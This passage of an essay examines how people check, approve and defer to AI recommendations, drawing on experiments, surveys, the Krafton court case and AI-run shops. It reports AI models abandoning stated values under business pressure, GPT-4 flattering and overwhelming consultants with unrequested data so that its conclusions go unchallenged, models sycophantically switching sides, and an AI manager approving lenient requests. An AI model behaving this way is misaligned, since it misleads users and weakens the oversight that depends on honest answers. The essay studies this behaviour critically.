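In each of Park's 20 scenarios, one option fits the values that vendors train their models to follow, and the other departs from those values to serve a legitimate business aim. In one scenario, contamination in a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either halt production to find the source or keep producing and monitor it. Each scenario had a neutral version and three others that added pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors. Each model answered every version 50 times, giving 4,000 answers per model. A reversal means that a model favoured the option that fits the vendors' values under neutral wording but the other option under pressure.

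| Model | Scenarios where it favoured the vendor-style option | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B after alignment training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

The vendors differed most on harm to third parties, where GPT-5 mini reversed in 78% of cases and Claude in 11%. Neither reversed at all on physical safety or honesty. Google's Gemini isn't in the table because it refused to answer many of the scenarios.

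In the ranking experiment, the two versions of Llama ranked shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability by priority for eight business decisions, 50 times each. Shareholders came first in 69% of rankings before the training and 28% after it, while customers went from 8% to 42%. The weights on the five priorities were about as unequal after the training as before. An executive who switched from one version to the other could get quite different plans without changing her instructions.

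The figure of 67% for the untrained Llama probably exaggerates its flexibility. It chose the vendor-style option 49% of the time across all 20 scenarios, about the rate expected by chance, and only 58% of the time on average in the ten where it favoured that option. A drop from 58% to just under 50% counts as a reversal, but with 50 answers per version, chance alone could sometimes cause that. The change in the trained model's defaults, from 10 scenarios to 19, is stronger evidence. All four models are small, the pressure consisted of short additions to a prompt, and Park has no figures for human managers, many of whom might also halt production in the food plant despite the threat of bankruptcy.

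When an agent draws up the list of options itself, it might leave out one that it almost never recommends, and the executive would have no sign that anything was missing. These experiments understate this problem because Park's models were given both options, and anyone reading their answers would see both.

### Answers to her questions

She could question the agent about its plan before signing. Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues studied what happened when consultants did this. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, written for the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes their study. The researchers followed 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. They logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the replies.

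When the consultants tried to validate its answers, GPT-4 mostly defended them. It first added statistics and other information supporting its original conclusion. If they kept pushing, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort and transparency, but didn't change its conclusion. If they still weren't satisfied, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that it sometimes flooded users with data and analyses they hadn't requested. This is almost the reverse of uncertainty absorption, but it may affect a busy executive similarly, because she can't check 30 new figures any more easily than one unsupported conclusion.

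Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, has criticised the study. He points out that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and doubts that the task had a correct answer. If it didn't, defending a recommendation against questions isn't necessarily a fault, and a good human analyst might do the same. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244 consultants rather than 72, so the 72 may be those whose attempts at validation the researchers analysed. Walsh describes what GPT-4 wrote but doesn't give the share of consultants who changed their minds because of it.

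In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), by contrast, other language models switched to the user's side in 56.1% of cases on average when the user rebutted their answer with a full argument, and in 84.5% when the rebuttal was casual, in a style the paper calls "sure". The consultants' experience may have differed partly because of how they challenged the model. Many of them asked GPT-4 to explain or justify its answer, which invites a defence, whereas a user who rebuts an answer tells the model that it is wrong.

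Both tendencies make the agent's reply to a challenge less useful to the executive, because the reply is informative only if the agent defends right plans more often than wrong ones. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that a plan is right for her, and that the agent always defends a right plan and defends a wrong one 90% of the time. After hearing it defend the plan, she should be just under 82% confident that the plan is right. If the agent gives way equally often whether the plan is right or wrong, she learns nothing when it does. She would learn more by asking for facts she can check, such as how many store trials there were and what happened in each.

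## How much people check AI recommendations

The executive can question the agent about its plan, but she learns whether its answers are right only if somebody checks them. In a company, employees often do this checking, and they have their own aims and get only part of the benefit from it. How carefully they check depends on how often they expect the AI system to be right without their help.

### An employee working beside the company's AI

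*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model so that the AI system works for the principal and a human employee is the subordinate. Suppose the retail chain buys such a system and keeps its human pricing analyst. With probability E, the system identifies the value of every project and selects the executive's favourite, at no extra cost. E therefore replaces her own checking in the model. The analyst still has initiative e and congruence α.

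If the AI system has formal authority, the analyst's effort satisfies

(1 − E)b = g′(e)

and if he has formal authority himself, it satisfies

(1 − βE)b = g′(e)

The person using the AI system is in the same position as the analyst in the 1997 model. They make less effort when the system is better, just as the analyst did when his boss checked more. Athey and colleagues describe this as falling "asleep at the wheel". Even when the person is in charge, they make less effort if they expect the system to suggest an option they like almost as much as their favourite.

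For example, let B = b = 1 and α = 0.9, and let effort cost e²/2. With the AI system in charge, the analyst's effort is 1 − E, and the executive gets

E + (1 − E)²α

If the system is informed 80% of the time, the analyst reduces his effort to 0.2. She gets 0.8 from the system and 0.036 from the analyst, or 0.836 in total. Without the system, the analyst would always have found the answer, and she would have got 0.9.

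| Chance that the AI is informed | Analyst's effort, AI in charge | Her payoff, AI in charge | Her payoff, analyst in charge (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

(The paper also derives a rule for who should be in charge when effort has this kind of cost, but the rule has the ratio of the two efforts upside down. The table uses the paper's payoff formulas directly.)

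An AI system in charge has to be informed at least 89% of the time for the executive to do better with it than without it. That threshold depends heavily on how good the analyst is. If he found the answer only half the time on his own (b = 0.5), the 80% system would raise her payoff from 0.45 to 0.82. When α is 0.9, an AI system in charge can make her worse off only if the analyst would otherwise have been informed more than 56% of the time.

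A company may therefore prefer an AI system weaker than the best it could get. A boss who can't credibly promise to check less can instead install a system that she and her subordinate both know is limited. Athey and colleagues distinguish four types of AI by who is in charge and whether the company gains from improving the system.

| | A better system helps | A worse system helps |
|---|---|---|
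| AI in charge | Replacement AI | Unreliable AI |
| Employee in charge | Augmentation AI | Antagonistic AI |

Replacement AI has the relevant information so often that the employee's effort hardly matters. Augmentation AI is fairly weak and supports an employee who shares most of the company's aims and works about equally hard regardless of how good the system is. Unreliable AI has decision authority because the employee's aims are too different from the company's, but the company limits its performance so that the employee keeps working on the cases it misses. Antagonistic AI supports an employee who would slack off if he liked its suggestions, so the company gives it a bias he dislikes, and he works harder to avoid relying on it.

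Athey gives a hiring example of the antagonistic type in a Stanford business school article about the paper (Miller, 2020). Suppose hiring managers prefer people who look like them, and the company trains an AI system that doesn't share this preference. The managers may read every application to argue for their own candidates. They work harder, but the bias remains because they still make the decisions. If the company lets the system overrule them, the bias shrinks and the managers lose their reason to read the applications.

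### Paying people to check

An employee may neglect to check an AI system's recommendations because checking is tedious, even if he doesn't care which project goes ahead. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on paying people to check. The pay needed to keep people looking for errors rises sharply as the errors become rarer, which Bastani and Cachon call the human–AI contracting paradox.

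Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, give a general version. An AI system gets each item wrong with probability p. An employee who makes effort e catches an error with probability q(e), at a cost to himself of c(e), and the employer can't see how hard he tries. If she pays him R for every correct item, he chooses the effort at which

R × p × q′(e) = c′(e)

Suppose a reviewer who puts effort e into checking an AI recommendation catches an error with probability q(e) = e, and his effort cost is c(e) = e²/2. If the employer wants him to catch half of the errors, he has to choose e = 0.5, which costs him 0.125 per item. To get him to do this, the employer has to pay a reward of R = 0.5/p for each error he catches, where p is the probability that a recommendation is wrong.

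| AI error rate | Pay per correct item | Errors caught per 1,000 items | Pay per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 50 | 95 |
| 1% | 50 | 5 | 9,950 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 0.5 | about 1,000,000 |

The pay is so high because almost all of it rewards the AI system's work. With an error rate of 1%, the employee collects 50 on 99.5% of items and could have collected it on 99% without checking any. Paying only for a random sample of items doesn't help, because the employer has to raise the payment in proportion. Yin and colleagues prove that even under more complicated rules, as long as they depend only on accuracy, pay grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero, though it may grow more slowly than in the table.

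The proof assumes that pay can't be negative. Fining the employee for missed errors would be much cheaper on average, but at an error rate of 1% the fine would have to be 50, which is 400 times his cost of checking an item.

If errors do little damage, the employer should stop checking once they are rare, so none of this matters. At an error rate of 1%, this much checking is worth the effort if a missed error costs the company more than 25, but it is worth the pay needed to motivate it only if a missed error costs more than 9,950. Between those amounts, the company goes without checks that it would pay for if it could see them being done. According to Knowledge at Wharton, it may then accept occasional failures, delay adopting the system, or choose a less reliable one that keeps people alert.

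Yin and colleagues propose that the employer plant errors. She makes the AI system give wrong answers on a small share of items whose right answers she knows, and pays the employee a bonus for each one he corrects. If she plants errors in 5% of items and pays 10 for each correction, he again makes an effort of 0.5. The bonuses average 0.25 per item, however rare the system's natural errors are. As natural errors become rarer, she still spends more per natural error caught, about 5 when the error rate is 10% and 526 when it is 0.1%, but this is far less than in the table.

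The employee must not be able to tell planted errors from natural ones, so Yin and colleagues suggest imitating the system's usual mistakes or reusing old ones that people have corrected. The method suits work with thousands of similar items, such as labelling images. It is harder to use for infrequent decisions, such as when a chain sets prices once a quarter and would have to give its executive a fake plan.

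### What a sensible person would check

A person who bears the whole loss from an error needs no bonus, but she should still check less as the AI system improves. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out by how much. Suppose that finding an error takes five minutes of searching on average, that fixing it takes ten, and that missing it costs 600 minutes later. If a draft contains an error with probability q, the best checking time in minutes is

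5 × ln(q/0.0085)

This gives 12 minutes of checking when q is 10%, 4 minutes when it is 2%, and none when it is below 0.85%. In the first two cases, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error, because she checks less as the system improves. A better system therefore saves her time, but it reduces errors in the finished drafts only once q is below 0.85%.

A reviewer who thinks that 1% of drafts contain errors when the true figure is 10% checks each draft for less than a minute. This saves her about 12 minutes per draft, but with the damage from missed errors included, each draft takes 33.5 minutes more than it should. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer checking figures from company filings. When the instructions understated the error rate by a factor of ten, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and 22.5% of briefs went out with a wrong figure, up from none. This result is consistent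 with the theory but isn't evidence about people.

Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, study a similar mistake by workers who divide their time among many projects. If workers judge the AI system correctly, a more capable one always increases their output. If they overrate it, they divide their time among too many projects, and over some range a more capable system lowers their total output. If they underrate it, they still gain from improvements, but more slowly. Experience may not correct these beliefs. Qi and Wang cite theoretical work by De Véricourt and Gurkan, in which people supervising a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, partly because they verify too few of the cases that would show this.

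Workers also differ in how well they can spot an AI system's mistakes. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows that small differences between workers can lead to very different behaviour. In its main example, a worker gets a task right 75% of the time by hand, and the AI system gets it right 65% of the time. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure. If she is bad at spotting errors, she does the task by hand as long as the effort is below 1.4 on the same scale. Above 1.4, she delegates the task and checks nothing, so a tiny increase in effort past that point lowers her success rate from 75% to 65%. A worker who can catch 60% of the system's errors also delegates, but she redoes the tasks where she catches an error and succeeds 81% of the time.

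Improving the system can make the first worker's results worse. Suppose doing the task by hand takes her 1 unit of effort, and the system's accuracy rises from 65% to 70%. She now prefers to delegate, so her success rate falls from 75% to 70%. This is a sensible choice given what she gains and loses, but her employer cares more about success and less about her effort, and would prefer that she still did the task by hand.

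Good advice can also put an end to useful enquiries. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model a person who receives AI advice, decides how much more to find out, and then acts. If there are only two possible states of the world, the advice never makes her decisions worse on average. With three, it can. In their example, a doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient:

| Patient's condition | Probability | Payoff from treatment |
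|---|---|---|
| Mild | 30% | 1 |
| Treatment would be harmful | 60% | −3 |
| Severe | 10% | 3 |

Without AI, the doctor orders tests mainly because the patient may be a severe case. The tests also identify some of the mild cases, and her decisions are worth 0.36 on average. If an AI system tells her with certainty whether the case is severe, she treats the patient when it is. When it isn't, further tests to separate the mild cases from the harmful ones are no longer worth their cost, so she stops testing and doesn't treat the patient. Her decisions are then worth only 0.30 on average, although the AI's advice is always correct. Both values follow from the payoffs and testing costs in Chen and colleagues' example. She is better off overall because she saves on testing, but patients with mild conditions miss a treatment that would have helped them.

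### Approvals of coding agents

An approval rate is a poor measure of how much people check an agent's proposals. If 97% of the proposals are good, a person who checks every one perfectly approves 97%, while a person who checks none approves 100%. To measure blind approval, a researcher has to know which proposals were bad and whether people approved them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, approve 97% of its requests for permission to run commands in manual mode. They reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, so they don't just click "yes" to everything. But they may reject a plan because they have changed their minds or want to add an instruction, so even the 39% doesn't measure how carefully they read.

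The 97% approval rate measures agreement. Anthropic takes it as a sign that many users click through by reflex, while acknowledging that most requests are probably safe. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a user who caught every dangerous one would have an approval rate only a tenth of a percentage point lower than a user who caught none. Users' settings are more revealing. At some point, 62% of users have turned off the permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests turned off. These users have stopped reviewing individual commands, which may or may not be a mistake.

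Anthropic also commissioned an experiment that comes much closer to measuring blind approval. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

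The testers had less to lose than ordinary users because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. Some may have read the command and assumed it was harmless there. Anthropic was also arguing for a change to its own product. Even so, 13.6% is so low that few testers can have been reviewing the commands properly, and the decline over a session suggests that repeated requests wore them down.

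Only six testers refused a command that auto mode had allowed. If people had reviewed every command in addition to auto mode, and had behaved as they did in the experiment, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. (A check that blocked everything would stop 100%, so these figures alone don't make auto mode a good reviewer.)

### Following wrong advice

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, planted errors in an AI assistant's advice. They say people show "cognitive surrender" when they adopt an AI system's answer with little scrutiny and treat it as their own. In their first experiment, 359 people in a university laboratory answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more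 than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

Of the 359 people, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot answered a random selection of the questions correctly and confidently gave the intuitive but wrong answer to the rest.

| | Share of answers that were correct |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
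| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong.

The 79.8% overstates how much the chatbot misled people, because many of them would have given the same intuitive wrong answer without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, but it includes questions that people answered without consulting the chatbot. If access to the chatbot made no difference on those questions, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points on the others. Access also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of the chatbot's advice was wrong.

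In two further experiments, Shaw and Nave put people under time pressure, and paid them for each correct answer while giving them feedback. Payment and feedback reduced the effect, but accuracy still rose when the chatbot was right and fell when it was wrong. Across all three experiments, with 1,372 participants, people who trusted AI more were more likely to surrender, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

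Shaw and Nave point out that surrender isn't always irrational. People who have found chatbots reliable have some reason to trust one on a short puzzle, and they didn't know that this one had instructions to mislead them. But people in Shaw and Nave's study could have worked out the answer in a minute or two, whereas uninformed principals in Fehr and colleagues' card game had no way to check the agent's recommendation before following it.

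Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found that better AI can make professionals less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), he had 181 recruiters assess 44 CVs each, with help from AI systems of varying quality. Recruiters with the better system made less effort, followed its recommendations more automatically and judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse one. Dell'Acqua could check their assessments against correct answers, so the experiment measured accuracy as well as agreement with the AI. The result fits Athey and colleagues' case for unreliable AI, at least for work in which the human still adds something.

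Radiologists in one study made a different mistake by giving an AI system's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes the study, which Alex Moehring and colleagues ran with hundreds of professional radiologists. The system was more accurate on its own than about three-quarters of them, but those with access to it did no better on average than those without. Those with access also treated the system's reading and their own as separate evidence, although both often came from the same information. The study measures how people combine advice with their own opinion, rather than how often they approve it blindly or agree with it.

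Radiologists can also rely on AI too much. Qi and Wang cite an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues (2023) in which incorrect AI results led radiologists to make wrong decisions in cases they would otherwise have got right. People probably find it hard to judge when to rely on an AI system because its mistakes differ from those a person would make. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) gives the example of an AI system that passes an MBA exam but fails a spelling test that almost anyone would pass. It also cites a study of consultants who became less productive with GPT-4 when they misjudged whether it could do a task.

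### Executives forecasting a share price

Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research*, described an experiment for *Harvard Business Review*. They showed nearly 300 managers and executives the recent share price of the chip-maker Nvidia and asked them to predict the price a month later. Half then asked ChatGPT questions, the other half talked to colleagues, and everyone could revise their forecast. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts got worse, while those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and their forecasts improved.

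Parra-Moyano and colleagues attribute the difference to the chatbot's authoritative tone and detailed answers, and to the lack of a sceptical colleague. This is plausible, but the accuracy result is much weaker evidence than a sample of 300 suggests, because everybody was predicting the same price. If Nvidia's shares had risen sharply that month, the optimists might have done better. The growth in confidence doesn't depend on the share price, and it matches what Shaw and Nave found.

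Nobody in the experiment approved or rejected a proposal, so it measures influence on opinions and provides no direct evidence about rubber-stamping. It also compares ChatGPT with colleagues, but an executive who signs a plan alone may have consulted neither.

### When overruling makes decisions worse

The principal in Aghion and Tirole's model overrules the agent only when the principal knows better, but real managers also do it on a hunch. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that had introduced a computerised test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018). After the firms adopted the test, the people they hired stayed about 15% longer. Managers could still hire a lower-scoring applicant over a higher-scoring one, and the more often a manager did this, the sooner that manager's hires tended to leave.

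If the managers had been using good information that the test lacked, their exceptions should have improved the results. They might have been choosing workers who would leave sooner but produce more, but Hoffman and colleagues found no sign of this in the firms where they could measure output. The study didn't assign managers at random, and the test was much simpler than a modern AI agent, but the study is still good evidence that a manager who overrules a recommendation isn't necessarily better informed than one who accepts it. It measures disagreement with the test and later outcomes, not whether the managers who followed the test had thought about its recommendations.

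Overruling an AI system helps only if the person is quite selective about when to do it. Suppose there are two options and the system picks the better one 80% of the time. Overruling it improves the results only if it is wrong in more than half of the cases where the person steps in, which is more than two and a half times its usual error rate. If the person overrules a random fifth of its recommendations, the share of correct decisions falls from 80% to 68%.

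In some tasks, people haven't managed to be that selective. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) cites a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, in which leaving the decision entirely to the AI system gave better results than combining it with people. NYU Stern's *Can AI Outperform Humans at Strategic Decision-Making?* reports that leading AI models were much better than experienced people at forecasting which new ventures would succeed. The researchers collected the forecasts before anybody knew the outcomes, so the outcomes can't have been in the models' training data. But the people and models worked separately, so the study doesn't show what people would have done with the models' forecasts.

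An earlier review by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) covers a much wider range of tasks, combining the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions, while creative tasks tended to show gains. Combining the two also tended to help where people were better than the AI system and to hurt where the system was better. The review predates today's systems. If these have overtaken people in more tasks, the same pattern would mean that human intervention now hurts more often.

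In a study by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), cited by Qi and Wang, retail managers departed from a system's revenue-maximising prices because they didn't trust it. Those departures are losses if the chain wants only revenue. But a manager who rejects a price because she expects customers to resent it may be protecting something the system's objective leaves out, and her decision would look like a mistake in a study that measures only revenue.

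## Executives and boards that act on AI advice

Most of the people in these experiments were students, software testers, recruiters or radiologists. Much less is known about senior executives, and many of the published figures on them come from surveys by companies that sell AI or data software.

Confluent, a data software company, surveyed 200 chief executives, managing directors and other top executives in Britain. Decision Marketing's *British bosses now ask AI whether they should use AI* reports that 62% said they use AI to make most of their decisions. Seventy percent said they second-guess their own judgement when it conflicts with an AI recommendation, and 65% said decision-making had become less collaborative.

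With 200 respondents, the survey's margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, but its wording is a bigger problem. An executive who has a chatbot summarise a report before every decision and one who does whatever the chatbot recommends could both say they use AI to make most of their decisions. Press accounts also disagree. Decision Marketing writes that 46% now rely more on AI than on colleagues' advice, while DIGIT writes that they would do so. The Harris Poll surveyed more than 800 senior data executives for another vendor, the software company Dataiku. IT Brief UK's *British data leaders most willing to bet jobs on AI decisions* (2025) gives the main finding in its headline, but data executives are often responsible for their companies' AI projects and can hardly be neutral about them.

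The best independent evidence suggests much lighter use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Over two-thirds used AI regularly, but average use was only an hour and a half a week, and a quarter didn't use it at all. That is enough time to consult a chatbot briefly about many decisions, so the survey doesn't refute Confluent's 62%, but it makes it unlikely that executives use AI for most of the work on most of their decisions.

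We cannot tell from any of these surveys who controlled a particular decision. To find out, we need cases with a record of who set the aim, who found the options, who could check them and who could stop the plan.

| | Set the aim | Found the options | Could check | Could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krafton's takeover of a games studio | The chief executive | ChatGPT and his staff | His staff, who warned him | The chief executive, and later a court |
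| Shops and a café run by AI agents | The companies running the experiments | The agents | The companies and the shop staff | The companies |
| Research at AI laboratories | People at the laboratories | People and, increasingly, agents | Researchers | The laboratories |

### A chief executive and his chatbot

*Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Will, 2026), a Delaware Court of Chancery opinion, describes a chief executive who followed much of a chatbot's plan. Krafton, a South Korean video game publisher, bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million. It promised up to $250 million more, called an earnout, if the studio's revenue was high enough. The studio's two founders and its chief executive, Ted Gill, kept control of its operations, including when to release games, and Krafton could fire them only for cause.

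In May 2025, Krafton's finance team forecast that releasing the game *Subnautica 2* that August would trigger an earnout of about $192 million. Krafton would owe $3.12 for every dollar of revenue the game's studio earned above a threshold. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, thought he had overpaid for the studio and feared looking like a "pushover".

On 2 June, Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, warned Kim that firing the studio's leaders, even with cause, probably wouldn't cancel the earnout and could lead to a lawsuit. Kim then asked ChatGPT, which also answered that the earnout would be difficult to cancel. At ChatGPT's suggestion, he set up a task force called Project X to negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio.

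He also asked ChatGPT what to do if there was no deal. It produced a strategy that included winning over fans with a message about quality, securing the rights to publish the game, preparing material for a legal defence, and combining aggressive tactics with softer ones. Will finds that Krafton followed most of these recommendations over the next month. It posted a message to fans on the studio's website, blocked the studio from publishing on Steam, the main online shop for its games, and sent the founders a legal letter. On 1 July, it fired all three leaders.

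The court ruled that Krafton had breached the contract. It reinstated Gill, returned control of the game's release to him, and extended the earnout period by the length of time he had been out of his job. The two sides settled in July 2026, before the court ruled on the money. Wilson reports in *Krafton settles Subnautica 2 lawsuit* that, as part of the settlement, Gill stepped down again and the game's developers will receive larger bonuses.

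I don't think ChatGPT had real authority here. Kim chose the aim before he consulted it. He was also an informed principal, since Park had told him about the legal risk and sent him the clause that gave the studio's leaders control. ChatGPT's first answer agreed with Park, but Kim kept looking for a way to get what he wanted, and ChatGPT supplied one.

Some of the steps may not have come from ChatGPT. Krafton's head of strategy was already circulating a draft of an announcement to fans on 4 June, and a human consultant could easily have suggested the legal letter. Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, including the conversation about cancelling the earnout. Without them, nobody can tell how much he had to press ChatGPT for a plan, or whether it repeated its warning.

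The case also shows that an AI system can be highly congruent with its user and still serve the company badly. The plan suited Kim's aim of avoiding the payment well, but Kim was an agent of Krafton's shareholders, and he had told Park, "It's not about the money". A chatbot or an employee like Park may object when the boss wants something unwise, but the boss can close the chat and start again, while the employee remains a witness.

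But he may not be able to keep the conversation private. *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies*, a note on the case by the law firm Sidley, warns that an executive's prompts may become evidence, and that legal privilege may not protect them if they don't involve a lawyer's advice.

### AI agents in charge of small businesses

In the second kind of case, the AI system makes the everyday decisions itself. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the company and Andon Labs, an AI testing firm, let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, and employees talked the agent, nicknamed Claudius, into selling them tungsten cubes far too cheaply.

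For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and added an AI "CEO", Seymour Cash, to manage Claudius. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the shop became profitable. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Anthropic says Cash approved about eight times as many of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently as it refused. Cash also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which reduce revenue too.

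That approval rate of nearly 90% doesn't prove that Cash was rubber-stamping, but the refunds suggest that many of the requests weren't sensible. Both agents ran on Claude, so the manager probably shared some of the shopkeeper's weaknesses. And since Anthropic changed the models, the tools and the management at about the same time, the manager may have contributed little to the profit.

Andon Labs has since set up larger businesses meant to have "no human decision-makers" (Fortune, 2026), including Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the owners gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. According to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), Luna hires staff and handles stock, prices and suppliers, while people greet customers and fill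 the shelves.

Andon Labs signed Andon Market's lease, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, and is the staff's legal employer, although the store's website calls Luna the "Owner". Luna has real authority over most daily decisions, but Andon Labs chose the aim and can end the experiment.

There were limits to what Andon Labs would accept from the AI agent at its café in Stockholm. The agent, called Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and set the baristas' pay. In Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, Andon Labs' Petersson says that the pay is good and that the company would have stepped in if it hadn't been. Somebody at Andon Labs therefore knew what Mona had decided and was ready to reverse it, whereas the pricing executive is not in that position for most of the plans she signs. The company has been more tolerant of other problems. One barista complained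 that Mona messages him at night, forgets his holiday requests and asks him to pay for supplies himself, and Petersson described examining such issues as part of the experiment.

*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona, an AI system that ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Mona is the baristas' boss but knows less than they do about the kitchen. That knowledge gives them some real authority, though they found out about the eggs only after Mona had ordered them.

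Mistakes like this cost Andon Labs little, and it decided in advance roughly how much it could lose, so it can reasonably let Luna and Mona make decisions that nobody has checked. The results are weaker evidence about whether agents can run ordinary businesses, because many customers come out of curiosity. Even with these customers, the café was struggling to make a profit in May 2026. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* put its sales since mid-April at just over $5,700, with less than $5,000 of its original budget left.

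### AI agents in AI research

The laboratories that build these agents also use them for their own research, where a bad decision could have serious consequences. Anthropic reported in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision.

The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It added that people still set its research priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

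Neither Anthropic's figure nor OpenAI's measures control, though the first seems to suggest that people are losing it and the second that they are keeping it. When Claude leads the work, a person may supervise it closely or hardly at all. When OpenAI's researchers intervened in a task, they were paying attention to it and could change what the agent did. In the successful tasks where they didn't intervene, they may have checked the work and found nothing wrong, or they may not have looked. OpenAI's figure also leaves out failed tasks, where researchers may have intervened too late or not at all.

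Both laboratories are measuring themselves, and Anthropic acknowledges using its own models to make the ratings. Both laboratories also have an interest in showing customers and investors how much their agents can do. The figures could still be accurate, and moderate errors in the ratings wouldn't erase a rise from under 1% to 26%.

### Reasons for not wanting to know

An executive may sometimes prefer not to know more about a plan. So far we have mostly assumed that she wants to know more and only lacks the time.

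Part of the reason is speed. DIGIT reports that 59% of the executives in Confluent's survey thought AI had raised expectations for fast and decisive responses. An executive who takes three days to review an AI plan looks slow if her colleagues approve theirs within an hour, and nobody sees the mistakes she prevents. In the same survey, 83% felt less stressed with AI's help, but that isn't evidence that their decisions improved.

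She may also want to share the blame. Suppose her reputation suffers a loss of 1 if she follows the agent and the plan fails, but a loss of 2 if she overrules it and her own plan fails. Exactly one of the two plans will work, and the agent's fails with probability q. Overruling the agent is better for her reputation only if

q > 2(1 − q)

or q above two-thirds. It is better for the company whenever q is above one half. When q is between one half and two-thirds, she signs a plan that she herself believes will probably fail.

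Experiments suggest that delegating reduces blame. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher let people either choose between a fair and an unfair division of money or delegate the choice to another person. When the delegate chose the unfair division, the victims mostly punished the delegate. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl found that people could avoid punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to a person. Both were laboratory studies with small stakes, and a board might be less forgiving than the participants were.

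The third reason is moral distance, which Nils Köbis and colleagues studied in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). In their main task, people reported the results of die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could profit by lying. When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. When a machine reported for them and they had to give it explicit rules, such as what to report when the die shows a two, about three-quarters were honest. When they could instead choose a goal for the machine, somewhere between accuracy and profit, fewer than 16% were honest.

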